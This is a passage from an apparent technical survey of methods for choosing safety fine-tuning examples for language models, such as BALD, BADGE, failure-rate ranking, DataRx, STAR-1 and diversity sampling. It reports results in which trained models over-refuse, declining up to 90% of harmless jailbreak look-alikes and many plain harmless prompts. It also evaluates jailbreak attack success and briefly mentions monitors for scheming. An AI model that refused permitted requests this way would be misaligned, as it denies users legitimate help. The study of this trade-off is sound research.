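Here $\theta$ ranges over the parameter settings that are plausible given the data so far. The formula is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The result is large when the settings make confident predictions that contradict each other.

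Two prompts can have the same average probability of 0.5 for a harmful response but different BALD scores. If every setting predicts 0.5, BALD is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. If half the settings predict 0.05 and half predict 0.95, BALD is $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits. Plain entropy is 1 bit for both prompts, and Houlsby and colleagues point out that selecting by entropy can therefore keep choosing inherently noisy examples. They also derived a version of BALD for preference pairs, where the uncertainty is over which response a person would prefer.

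For neural networks, researchers usually approximate the range of settings with Monte Carlo dropout, which means running one network several times with different random parts switched off.

Like D-optimality, BALD ignores which inputs the model will have to handle, as *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out.

BALD also scores each example alone, so a batch of the top ten may contain ten versions of one request. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) tested the effect of near-copies on a standard set of handwritten digits. They put three slightly noisy copies of every image in the pool and chose ten images at a time. BALD did worse than random selection, while their method, BatchBALD, still performed well. BatchBALD measures how much the labels of the whole batch would jointly reveal about the parameters, so a near-copy adds little to the score. On the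 original images, it needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy, against 120 for BALD. The joint score is submodular, so greedy selection has the 63% guarantee here too.

BADGE, the method of Ash and colleagues, combines uncertainty with diversity. For each unlabeled example, it treats the model's most likely label as if it were correct and computes the gradient for the last layer. If $z$ is the feature vector entering that layer, the part of the gradient that belongs to label $i$ is

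$$(g_x)_i = \big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[\,i = \hat y\,]\big)\, z ,$$

where $\hat y$ is the most likely label and the indicator equals 1 for that label and 0 for the others. When the model is nearly certain, all these parts are close to zero and the gradient is short.

BADGE then samples the batch one example at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between an example's gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. It rarely picks a near-copy of a chosen example, because the two gradients are almost the same. Examples with confident predictions all have gradients near zero, so once BADGE has picked one, it is unlikely to pick another.

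BADGE generally matched or beat the best alternative across seven datasets, several network types and all three batch sizes. Ash and colleagues also noticed that choosing for diversity often worked better in early rounds and choosing for uncertainty in later ones. A small safety budget might run out before choosing for uncertainty works better, although a pretrained language model starts with far more training than the networks in these experiments did.

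On language models, selecting by uncertainty alone has worked better than BADGE. Kessler and colleagues trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and logic. In each round they selected 1,000 problems, had a stronger model produce a new problem from each, and retrained the smaller model on all the new problems so far. Random selection needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best method on each dataset. Selecting by the model's loss on its own responses worked best overall, and BADGE did little better than random. The researchers suspect that generating new problems is noisy and that selecting for diversity increases the noise.

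They also tried selecting problems whose answers a separate reward model rated poorly. On one of the four tasks, an arithmetic puzzle, this did worse than random selection because the reward model favored long answers. A developer who ranks safety prompts with an automated judge risks the same result if the judge has a similar bias.

### Uncertainty and difficulty

A developer choosing refusal examples already knows the right outcome for each prompt, so another option is to rank prompts by how often the model gets them wrong.

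Let $p$ be the probability that the model responds harmfully to a prompt. The variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is also an example's weight in the Fisher information of a logistic regression. This variance peaks at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. A difficulty score is $p$ itself, so it is highest for prompts on which the model always responds harmfully.

| Failure rate $p$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
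|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty $p(1-p)$ | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Difficulty $p$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The difficulty and uncertainty scores rank prompts in the same order up to a failure rate of one half and in opposite orders above it. A prompt that gets a harmful response 95% of the time is the most difficult in the table, yet it ties for the lowest uncertainty score.

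The gradient in BADGE gives a good reason to choose difficult prompts. With two outcomes, safe and harmful, its length is $\sqrt{2}\,\min(p, 1-p)\,\|z\|$, which peaks at $p = 1/2$ like the other uncertainty scores. If the developer uses the correct label, "safe", instead of the model's guess, the length becomes $\sqrt{2}\,p\,\|z\|$. Training on a safe response therefore tends to produce the largest last-layer gradients on the prompts where the model is most likely to fail.

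A larger training update doesn't always improve the model more. On their reasoning tasks, Kessler and colleagues got better results using the loss on the model's own answers than the loss on the correct answers.

There is direct evidence that safety fine-tuning works better with prompts the model fails on than with prompts it already handles safely. In a preliminary test for DataRx, Zhang and colleagues ran three models on harmful prompts and divided the prompts into "easy" ones, which the model already refused, and "hard" ones, which got an unsafe response. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so the two training sets differed only in their prompts. Training on the hard prompts led to lower attack success rates for all three models.

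### Self-mined hardness

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, replaced this division into easy and hard with a continuous score. They used two models that had already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection in which harmful requests are disguised as role-play, hypothetical scenarios and the like.

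They sampled 5,000 of these prompts, drew 64 responses to each from the model itself, and had three judge models classify every response. A prompt's harmful rate is the share of its 64 responses that at least two judges called harmful. A prompt was eligible for training if its rate was above 0 and below 1. At a rate of 0 there is no failure to correct, and at a rate of 1 there is no safe response to use as a training target.

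On the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never got a harmful response and 5 always did, which left 2,388. On the 3B model, the figures were 2,504 and 8, which left 2,488. For each eligible prompt, the researchers picked one of the model's own safe responses at random and used the same response throughout the experiment. They then compared five training sets, or arms:

- **Hard:** the eligible prompts in order, from the highest harmful rate to the lowest.
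- **Random:** the same prompts in random order.
- **Control:** ordinary harmless prompts.
- **Hard-Mixed:** the Hard sequence, alternating with harmless look-alikes. These are prompts written like jailbreaks that ask for nothing harmful, paired with responses in which the model helped.
- **Random-Mixed:** the Random sequence, alternating with the same look-alikes.

They trained with LoRA and compared the arms halfway through the eligible prompts, after 1,194 prompts on the 8B model and 1,244 on the 3B model. At that point, Hard had trained on the hardest half and Random on a random half. The mixed arms had also trained on an equal number of look-alikes. The table gives the attack success rate on held-out WildJailbreak prompts and the shares of look-alikes and plain harmless prompts refused.

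| Arm | 8B: attacks | 8B: look-alikes | 8B: plain | 3B: attacks | 3B: look-alikes | 3B: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
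| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Without look-alikes in the training data, the choice of prompts made little difference. In both arms, attack success fell to between 1% and 3%, and the models learned to refuse most prompts that resemble a jailbreak. They also refused about a third to a half of the plain harmless prompts.

The choice of prompts mattered more when look-alikes were mixed in. Training the 8B model on the hardest half gave an attack success rate of 5.1%, compared with 7.9% for a random half, but the model also refused 49.0% of the look-alikes instead of 30.0%. The 3B results show the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push the model toward refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, while a broader selection teaches it finer distinctions.

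A developer could also make the model more cautious by using a random half with fewer look-alikes. If the 8B results moved in a straight line between Random-Mixed and Random, reaching 5.1% attack success this way would mean refusing about 58% of the look-alikes, compared with 49% for Hard-Mixed. The same estimate for the 3B model is 75%, compared with 66% for Hard-Mixed. This is only weak evidence for choosing hard prompts, because the true relationship is probably curved and the researchers didn't test any mixtures in between.

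The researchers trained each arm only once per model. On the 3B model, the Control arm lowered attack success by more than 8 points without any safety examples, so a gap of about 3 points between two arms could be partly chance, although it went the same way on both models. The researchers also chose the halfway point after seeing the distribution of harmful rates. They measured over-refusal but not performance on unrelated tasks, so the capability loss is unknown.

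The Random arm is also a stronger baseline than ordinary random selection because it draws only from eligible prompts. About half of a random sample from the original 5,000 would have been prompts that never got a harmful response. The experiment therefore tests the benefit of ranking failures but provides little evidence about the benefit of screening out prompts the model already handles, which may be larger.

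It also doesn't show whether difficulty is a better guide than uncertainty. On the 8B model, the cutoff for the hardest half was a harmful rate of about 9%, and 115 prompts had rates of 80% or more, so ranking by uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, would have selected at least 90% of the same prompts. With a budget of 100, however, the two rankings would select entirely different prompts, because the 100 hardest all have rates of at least 80%, while the 100 most uncertain all have rates between 40% and 60%.

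The scoring took 320,000 responses and three verdicts on each. This may still be cheaper than paying people to write refusals, but it's a lot of computation for about 1,200 training prompts. Eight responses per prompt would be enough to find most of the prompts on which the model often fails, though not to rank them precisely.

### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear classifier to predict from a reasoning model's internal activity whether it would refuse, and called the predicted probability the refusal score. In poorly aligned models, the score often stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful prompt, then dropped sharply just before the answer.

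Their selection method, Cliff-as-a-judge, ranks each candidate by the size of this drop:

$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I' ,$$

where $I$ is the refusal score at its plateau during the reasoning and $I'$ is the score at the end. The idea is that the model has already detected the harm in these cases, so a little training should be enough to carry the refusal through to the answer.

Yin and colleagues chose the top 700 of about 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples and compared them with the full set, with examples selected by keyword rules, and with examples selected by a moderation model. The results below are for two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. JailbreakBench contains direct harmful requests, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

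| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench attacks (8B / 7B) | WildJailbreak attacks (8B / 7B) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (8B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 43.4% |
| Moderation model | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
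| Cliff-as-a-judge | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

Training on the 700 examples produced most of the safety gain with less than 2% of the data. But Yin and colleagues didn't train on a random set of 700, so we can't tell whether the selection method was responsible. Bianchi and colleagues had good results with similar numbers of randomly chosen questions, and a random 700 might have done as well here. We also can't attribute the smaller loss on MMLU-Pro to the selection method, because training on 57 times fewer examples would probably do less damage however the developer chose them. The comparison also leaves out over-refusal.

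DataRx ranks examples by a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues did compare its selections with random sets of equal size. They added 1% of safety data from BeaverTails, a noisy public dataset, to the training data for seven ordinary tasks. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate was 20.2% with no safety data, 59.2% with random safety examples and 13.7% with examples chosen by DataRx.

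Much of that difference arises because DataRx considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, whereas the random sets could include anything in the dataset. When the researchers drew a random set of these refusals, balanced across types of harm, attack success was 27.9%. Filtering and balancing therefore account for about two-thirds of the improvement over random selection, and the gap score accounts for the rest. On Aegis, a cleaner dataset, the three figures were much closer, at 7.5% for random examples, 6.0% for balanced refusals and 4.3% for DataRx.

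### How these methods fail

Mislabeled examples are a serious problem for any method that looks for failures, because a wrong label makes a correct response look like a failure. Suppose that 40 of 2,000 candidate prompts are harmless requests labeled harmful. A good model answers all 40, so a score based on failure to refuse puts them at the top. A random draw of 100 prompts would contain about two of them, but the 100 highest-scoring prompts could include all 40, and training on them would teach the model to refuse harmless requests. Judging the content of the responses, as Gupta and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Using three judges reduces the effect of any one judge's mistakes, but doesn't help when all three make the same mistake.

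Other examples are correctly labeled but too hard for the model to learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight active learning methods on answering questions about images, using five models and four datasets. The methods did little or no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. The researchers traced the problem to groups of questions that the models couldn't learn to answer, such as those that require reading text in the image or knowing what a car's emblem stands for. The models stayed uncertain about these questions, so the methods kept choosing them. When the researchers removed such questions from the pool, active learning improved.

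Lone outliers are often labeling errors, but these questions came in clusters, which makes them harder to spot. In a safety pool, the equivalent might be requests whose harm depends on slang or technical knowledge that the model lacks. Experiments on data pruning have found that even hard examples that a model can learn may be a poor choice when the budget is very small.

Gupta and colleagues rank each prompt separately, as do DataRx and Cliff-as-a-judge, so the selected prompts can still be redundant. If one role-play template reliably elicits harmful responses, dozens of prompts built on it can fill the top of the list. The harmful rate also ignores severity, so a prompt that often produces mildly bad advice outranks one that occasionally produces instructions for a weapon. Gupta and colleagues suggest adding the severity and variety of the harmful responses to the score.

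The eligibility rule drops a prompt if none of the model's 64 sampled responses is safe to train on. It removed only 5 prompts for one model and 8 for the other in their experiment, but both models already refused most harmful requests. A prompt that the model answers harmfully 99% of the time has about a 53% chance of being dropped. A model with little safety training would have many such prompts, and they are its worst failures. Gupta and colleagues propose having a safer model write a safe response for these prompts, which the target model then rephrases in its own style. A developer could also use a standard refusal, as Zhang and colleagues did in their test of easy and hard prompts.

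Uncertainty scores miss the same prompts for a different reason. When a model almost always complies with a prompt, the outcome is nearly certain, so entropy, margin and $p(1-p)$ all rank the prompt near the bottom, and BADGE computes a short gradient. Disagreement scores don't help either if every plausible parameter setting makes the same mistake. Cliff-as-a-judge measures a drop in the refusal score during reasoning, so it misses prompts where the model never detects the harm and the score is low throughout. These methods work best on behavior that the model already gets right some of the time.

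Measuring failure rates catches confident mistakes but can miss rare ones. If a prompt gets a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts, 64 samples have only a 6% chance of including one, yet a widely used model could produce that response many times a day.

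## Choosing for diversity and coverage

A list of the prompts that a model fails most often can be full of near-copies, because each prompt is scored separately. Diversity methods group the candidates or compare them with each other, then spread the budget across the pool. Most need only an embedding of each candidate, which is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so developers can often use these methods before anyone has written a refusal or judged a response.

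### Five ways to spread a selection

Random selection can miss a rare kind of harm. If 1% of a large pool concerns forged prescriptions, a random draw of 100 examples has about a 37% chance of including none. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the pool into categories and drawing the same number of examples at random from each. It ignores differences within a category, so it can still draw near-duplicates. An odd example is also more likely to be drawn when its category is small.

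Prototype selection also starts from categories but takes the most typical examples. For a category $c$ with examples $D_c$, it averages their embeddings $E(d)$ and ranks each example by how closely its own embedding points in the same direction as the average:

$$\bar v_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d \in D_c} E(d), \qquad s(d) = \cos\big(E(d), \bar v_c\big).$$

Outliers score low. Near-copies can score high, because a large group of them shifts the average toward itself, and all its members then rank near the top.

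The k-center method needs no categories. It looks for the $k$ examples that leave no candidate far from a chosen one:

$$\min_{|S|=k}\ \max_{i \in P}\ \min_{j \in S}\ \Delta(x_i, x_j),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between two embeddings. Finding the exact solution is computationally hard, but a greedy version repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from everything chosen so far. The largest remaining distance, called the covering radius, is then at most twice the smallest possible.

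Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave a theoretical reason to make this radius small. They treated active learning as a search for a coreset, a small subset that trains a model about as well as the full set. If the model fits the chosen examples perfectly, its average loss over the whole pool is, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, no more than

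$$\delta\,(\lambda_\ell + \lambda_\eta L C) + \sqrt{\frac{L^2 \log(1/\gamma)}{2n}} .$$

Here $\delta$ is the covering radius, $n$ is the size of the pool, $C$ is the number of classes and $L$ is the largest possible loss. The two $\lambda$ terms limit how fast the loss and the true label probabilities can change between neighboring inputs. The number of chosen examples doesn't appear in the bound, so labeling another example improves it only if doing so shrinks the radius.

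On three image classification tasks, k-center selection beat random selection and every other method that Sener and Savarese tried. It did less well on language in the experiment by Bhatt and colleagues, likely because the greedy rule selects outliers early. Sener and Savarese's full method can leave a few points uncovered, but they capped these at one in 10,000, which allows none in a pool of 2,483 safety examples.

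Facility location, which worked best for Bhatt and colleagues, scores a chosen set by adding up how well it represents each candidate. One stray prompt has little effect on this score, whereas it can determine the whole score in k-center selection. Adding a near-copy of a chosen example raises the score by almost nothing, but a large group of similar prompts still gets a representative before a small group does.

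A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets in which sets of similar items are unlikely. The probability of drawing $S$ is

$$\Pr(S) \propto \det(L_S), \qquad L_{ij} = q_i\, q_j\, s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of two examples, $q_i$ is the quality of one, and $L_S$ keeps only the rows and columns of $L$ that belong to $S$. For two examples the determinant is $q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - s_{12}^2)$. If all qualities are equal, a pair with similarity 0.1 is about five times as likely as a pair with similarity 0.9, and two exact copies never appear together. The quality term can hold the model's failure rate on each prompt, which combines diversity with difficulty. Greedy D-optimal selection uses a closely related determinant but always takes the largest gain, while this method draws at random.

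A hypothetical pool of ten prompts on a line shows how the methods differ. Six copies of a lock-picking request are at 0, three copies of a forgery request are at 4, and one piece of garbled text is at 12. The labeling model tags the garbled text as forgery, two prompts at distance $\Delta$ have similarity $e^{-\Delta^2/4}$, and the budget is two prompts.

| Method | Chance of picking the garbled text | Chance of picking two copies |
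|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20% | 40% |
| Stratified sampling | 25% | 0% |
| Prototypes | 0% | 0% |
| k-center | 100% | 0% |
| Facility location | 0% | 0% |
| Determinantal point process | 33% | 0% |

With a budget of four, prototype selection would take two copies of each request. Removing near-copies first is cheap and avoids this.

Outliers are harder to deal with because a single request about a rare and serious harm may lie as far from the other prompts as the garbled text does. Distance alone can't distinguish them, so someone has to read the outliers before deciding whether to drop them.

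### Stratified and prototype selection tested on refusals

Pham and colleagues tested category-based selection. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from the pool of 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues built. A language model sorted the safety examples into categories of harm.

Pham and colleagues also used a classifier to sort the pool by behavior, into types such as refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, and helpful answers to harmless ones. The pool also contains needless refusals, such as a response that treats a question about Kentucky's robbery laws as a plan for a robbery. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, so the researchers also ran each selection method on those refusals alone.

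The table gives mean harm scores for 700 harmful prompts, on the 0-to-4 scale that Bianchi and colleagues used. Without safety data, the score was 2.37. The ± figures are the reported confidence intervals, and those for random selection come from ten trials.

| Safety examples | Random | Stratified | Stratified, refusals only | Prototypes | Prototypes, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 2.06 | 2.09 |
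| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Stratified refusals had their largest advantage over random selection, 0.29, at 150 examples. The gap exceeded the two methods' combined margin of error at every budget from 50 to 250 examples, but not at 350 or more. For stratified sampling without the refusal filter, the gap exceeded the combined margin only at 150 examples and, narrowly, at 1,000.

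100 stratified refusals scored as well as about 135 random examples, 150 as well as about 205, and 250 as well as about 325, based on linear interpolation between neighboring budgets. Stratifying therefore improved the score about as much as adding roughly a third more random examples. A developer with spare examples could add them instead, at the risk of more over-refusal.

Attack success rates followed a similar pattern on a second benchmark, SALAD-Bench. With 150 examples, they were 27.4% for random selection, 23.4% for stratified sampling and 20.4% for stratified refusals. With 1,000, all three were between 6% and 7.2%. SALAD-Bench is a useful check because the main test could favor a balanced training set, since its 700 prompts came from the same family of categories as the labels used for stratifying.

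Prototype selection beat random selection up to 150 examples, tied with it at 250 and did worse from 350 onward. Sener and Savarese saw a related method fail on images and suggested that random examples already cover the cluster centers. A few typical refusals may teach the main pattern quickly, while a larger training set needs some less typical examples.

The prototype figures have no confidence intervals, however, because the method always picks the same examples, though training can still vary from run to run. Pham and colleagues also tested a method that selects examples by their similarity to a labeled outside dataset. With refusals only, its harm score was 1.39 at 100 examples and 1.44 at 150, so the smaller budget did slightly better. The 41% reduction in harm that they highlight appears to come from the 1.39 score, which took 0.5% extra training data, not the 0.05% stated in their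 abstract.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of diversity from that of the refusal filter, because the results table doesn't include a random sample drawn only from refusals. At 100 examples, balancing the categories lowered the score by 0.02, and adding the filter lowered it by another 0.23. At 150, the reductions were 0.16 and 0.13. The filter may account for most of the benefit at the smallest budgets.

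Four other models gave similar results at 50 and 100 examples. Stratified refusals had a lower mean harm score than random selection in all eight comparisons, though for Mistral with 100 examples the difference was only 0.02.

### Diversity compared with targeting the model's weaknesses

Zhang and colleagues later tested the same two refusal-only methods against DataRx, which ranks examples by what the current model lacks. DataRx measures refusal strength with two sets of 100 reference examples, one of refusals and one of harmful compliance. At each layer $l$ of the model, it averages the internal activity for each set to get the centers $C_r^l$ and $C_c^l$, then scores a prompt and response $d$ by

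$$s^l(d) = \cos\big(h^l(d), C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d), C_c^l\big),$$

where $h^l(d)$ is the activity at the end of the response. It averages this over all layers to get $R(d)$. The gap that determines a candidate's rank is $R$ for the dataset's refusal minus $R$ for the model's own response.

On a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own response, which contained harmful suggestions, scored −0.10. The gap of 0.24 ranked the example near the top. On a question about robbing the Louvre, the model's own refusal was already stronger than the dataset's, so the gap was slightly negative.

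The table shows average attack success rates after training on seven ordinary tasks, with 1% of safety data added. That is about 70 to 100 examples per task.

| Safety data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, stratified refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, prototype refusals | 31.1% | 27.7% | 69.4% |
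| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, stratified refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, prototype refusals | 6.8% | 7.7% | 32.7% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Both diversity methods beat random selection in all six comparisons, which is useful confirmation from a different research group. But spreading a selection across categories doesn't remove bad examples, and on BeaverTails, the noisier dataset, both methods left Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 less safe than using no safety data.

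DataRx did better than stratified refusals by 9 to 14 points on BeaverTails and by 1 to 3 points on Aegis, so simple balancing captured most of the benefit on clean data. The smallest differences deserve little weight, because Zhang and colleagues report Llama 3 rates of 17.2% and 5.5% for DataRx on the two datasets in another table.

A separate comparison supports using the model's own response. When Zhang and colleagues ranked examples only by the strength of the dataset's refusal, attack success was higher for every model and dataset than when they ranked by the gap. On Llama 3 with Aegis, for example, it was 3.4% instead of 0.7%. They didn't try selecting the examples with the largest gaps within each category, which would be an easy way to combine targeting with diversity.

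Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the longest responses, a rule that Zhao and colleagues had found effective for general helpfulness. With Aegis, Llama 3's attack success rate was 53.7% under this rule, compared with 7.5% under random selection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra text in long responses doesn't make the refusal stronger.

### How STAR-1 reached 1,000 examples

*STAR-1* describes a larger project that combines diversity with quality filtering. The researchers collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, some written by people, some by models and some from templates. They then removed near-copies by comparing word sequences, word frequencies and embeddings. By their thresholds, more than 90% of the collection was redundant, which left 40,961 requests.

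The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer for each request, guided by a written policy for that request's category of harm. GPT-4o graded the results on safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.

The last step reduced these to 1,000 while keeping a balance across sources and eight categories of harm. Let $p_s$ be the share of the remaining examples that come from an example's source and $p_c$ the share that belong to its category. If both shares are at least average, the example's discard score is

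$$p_s \times p_c ,$$

and otherwise it is zero. The procedure repeatedly removes an example with the highest score. An example whose source supplies 30% of the set and whose category makes up 25% scores 0.075, so it goes before one with shares of 10% and 20%, which scores 0.02. A rare source or a rare category protects an example completely.

Training on the 1,000 examples raised the average safety rate of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from 55.7% to 94.6%, while its average reasoning score fell from 56.3% to 55.2%. Two sets of comparisons help explain the gain. The table below gives safety rates for two smaller models. SafeChain is another safety dataset for reasoning models.

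| Training data | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples with lower grades | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, final 1,000 examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| STAR-1, final 1,000 without the reasoning | 54.1% | 79.2% |

The grades and the written reasoning clearly mattered, so STAR-1 is good evidence for filtering by quality. It provides little evidence of how much the final step of balancing for diversity added, because there is no comparison with training on a random 1,000 of the 2,368 examples with full marks.

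### Safety data and the training that comes after it

The behavior a safety set teaches may also have to survive later training by someone else. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* whether the safety set should resemble the data used in that later training. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting selection method TaskVary but don't test it.

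The method averages the cosine similarity between each safety example's representation and those of all the later task's examples, then keeps the safety examples with the lowest averages. Hsiung and colleagues safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 or 5,000 examples from a pool of 7,774, choosing the least similar, the most similar or a random set. They then trained each version on a new task. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts before and after training on two harmless tasks: the Alpaca instructions and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

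| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

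The least similar examples held up best. Most of their advantages over random selection are only 1 or 2 points, too small to trust individually, but the overall pattern is more convincing. Across Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 2B, with two harmless and two harmful tasks, the least similar examples beat random ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Part of the advantage on the 13B model may predate the later training, because the versions trained on the least similar examples were already giving fewer unsafe responses.

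Hsiung and colleagues propose that safety data similar to the later training data activates the same internal pathways, so the later training overwrites the weights that encode refusal. To check this, they tracked the models during training on harmful examples. After 20 steps, 82.0% of responses were unsafe with the most similar safety data, 79.3% with random data and 79.0% with the least similar. This fits the explanation, but the least similar and random sets differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

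Adding more safety data helped more than choosing it by similarity. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 random examples cut the rate of unsafe responses by 15 percentage points after Alpaca and 12 after SAMSum. Including safety examples in the later training helped even more. When they made up 3% of the SAMSum training data, the model with the 5,000 least similar examples gave unsafe responses 2.0% of the time instead of 35.7%. Choosing by similarity also requires the later task's data in advance, which a company running a fine-tuning service may have but a developer releasing an open model does not.

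Whether safety examples should resemble the task data may depend on when the safety training happens. In the DataRx experiments, which mixed safety and task data in the same training run, rewriting the Aegis examples to look like the task data lowered attack success on all three models, including from 13.8% to 9.6% on Qwen2.5. A shared format may help refusal carry over to prompts that look like the task. Hsiung and colleagues, by contrast, studied refusals that had to survive a separate training run afterwards.

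### Coverage of what?

Every method here spreads examples across something the developer has chosen to measure, usually topics or positions in an embedding. Neither is the same as the range of ways a model can fail.

In the phrasing experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, questions gave worse protection than instructions on the same topics. The eight categories in STAR-1 didn't prepare a model for harmful goals scattered across a long text. Those categories also cover only harm, and two models trained on STAR-1 wrongly refused, on average, about 31% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

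Responses vary too. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses four training sets that share the same harmful prompts. In one set, every response is the same sentence. In another, the refusals come in ten styles, including witty and poetic ones. A method that measures diversity from prompts alone would give all four sets the same score.

Multilingual data is a particular problem for embeddings. A multilingual embedding may put a request and its translation at almost the same point. A k-center or facility location method would then skip the translation as a near-copy, even if the model refuses the request in English and complies with it in the other language. An embedding trained mostly on English could instead make every request in a less common language look like an outlier.

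Stratifying by several properties at once quickly produces too many combinations for a small budget. Fourteen topics, five styles of request and four languages make 280 combinations, more than a budget of 150 examples can cover. A developer can instead balance each property separately, so that every topic, style and language gets a fair share of the examples, even though some combinations will be missing. The discard rule in STAR-1 does roughly this for source and category. The developer can then use failure rates to decide which combinations need extra examples.

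Even broad training data may not help with a new kind of failure. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested this on guard models, which check another model's output for unwanted behavior. Training on more kinds of failure reliably helped them detect scheming, but for some other kinds it made no difference or made detection worse. Guard models only classify text, so this is indirect evidence about refusal training, but it's still a reason to test on kinds of failure that the training set leaves out. In unlearning, too, a diverse forget set can do more damage to what the model should keep.

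### Failures that are missing from the pool

A selection method can only choose examples that are in the pool. Sener and Savarese's covering radius is the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen example, so it can be tiny even when the pool contains no examples of some kind of attack. Their guarantee also assumes that the pool is a random sample of the inputs the model will receive, an assumption that people deliberately break when they look for gaps in the safety data.

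A developer can roughly estimate how incomplete a pool is by sorting its prompts into kinds and counting the kinds that appear only once. If 2,000 prompts include 40 such kinds, then about 2% (40/2,000) of further prompts from the same source should belong to kinds not yet seen. This method, called Good–Turing estimation in statistics, applies only to that source, so a developer can't use it to estimate what a determined attacker would find.

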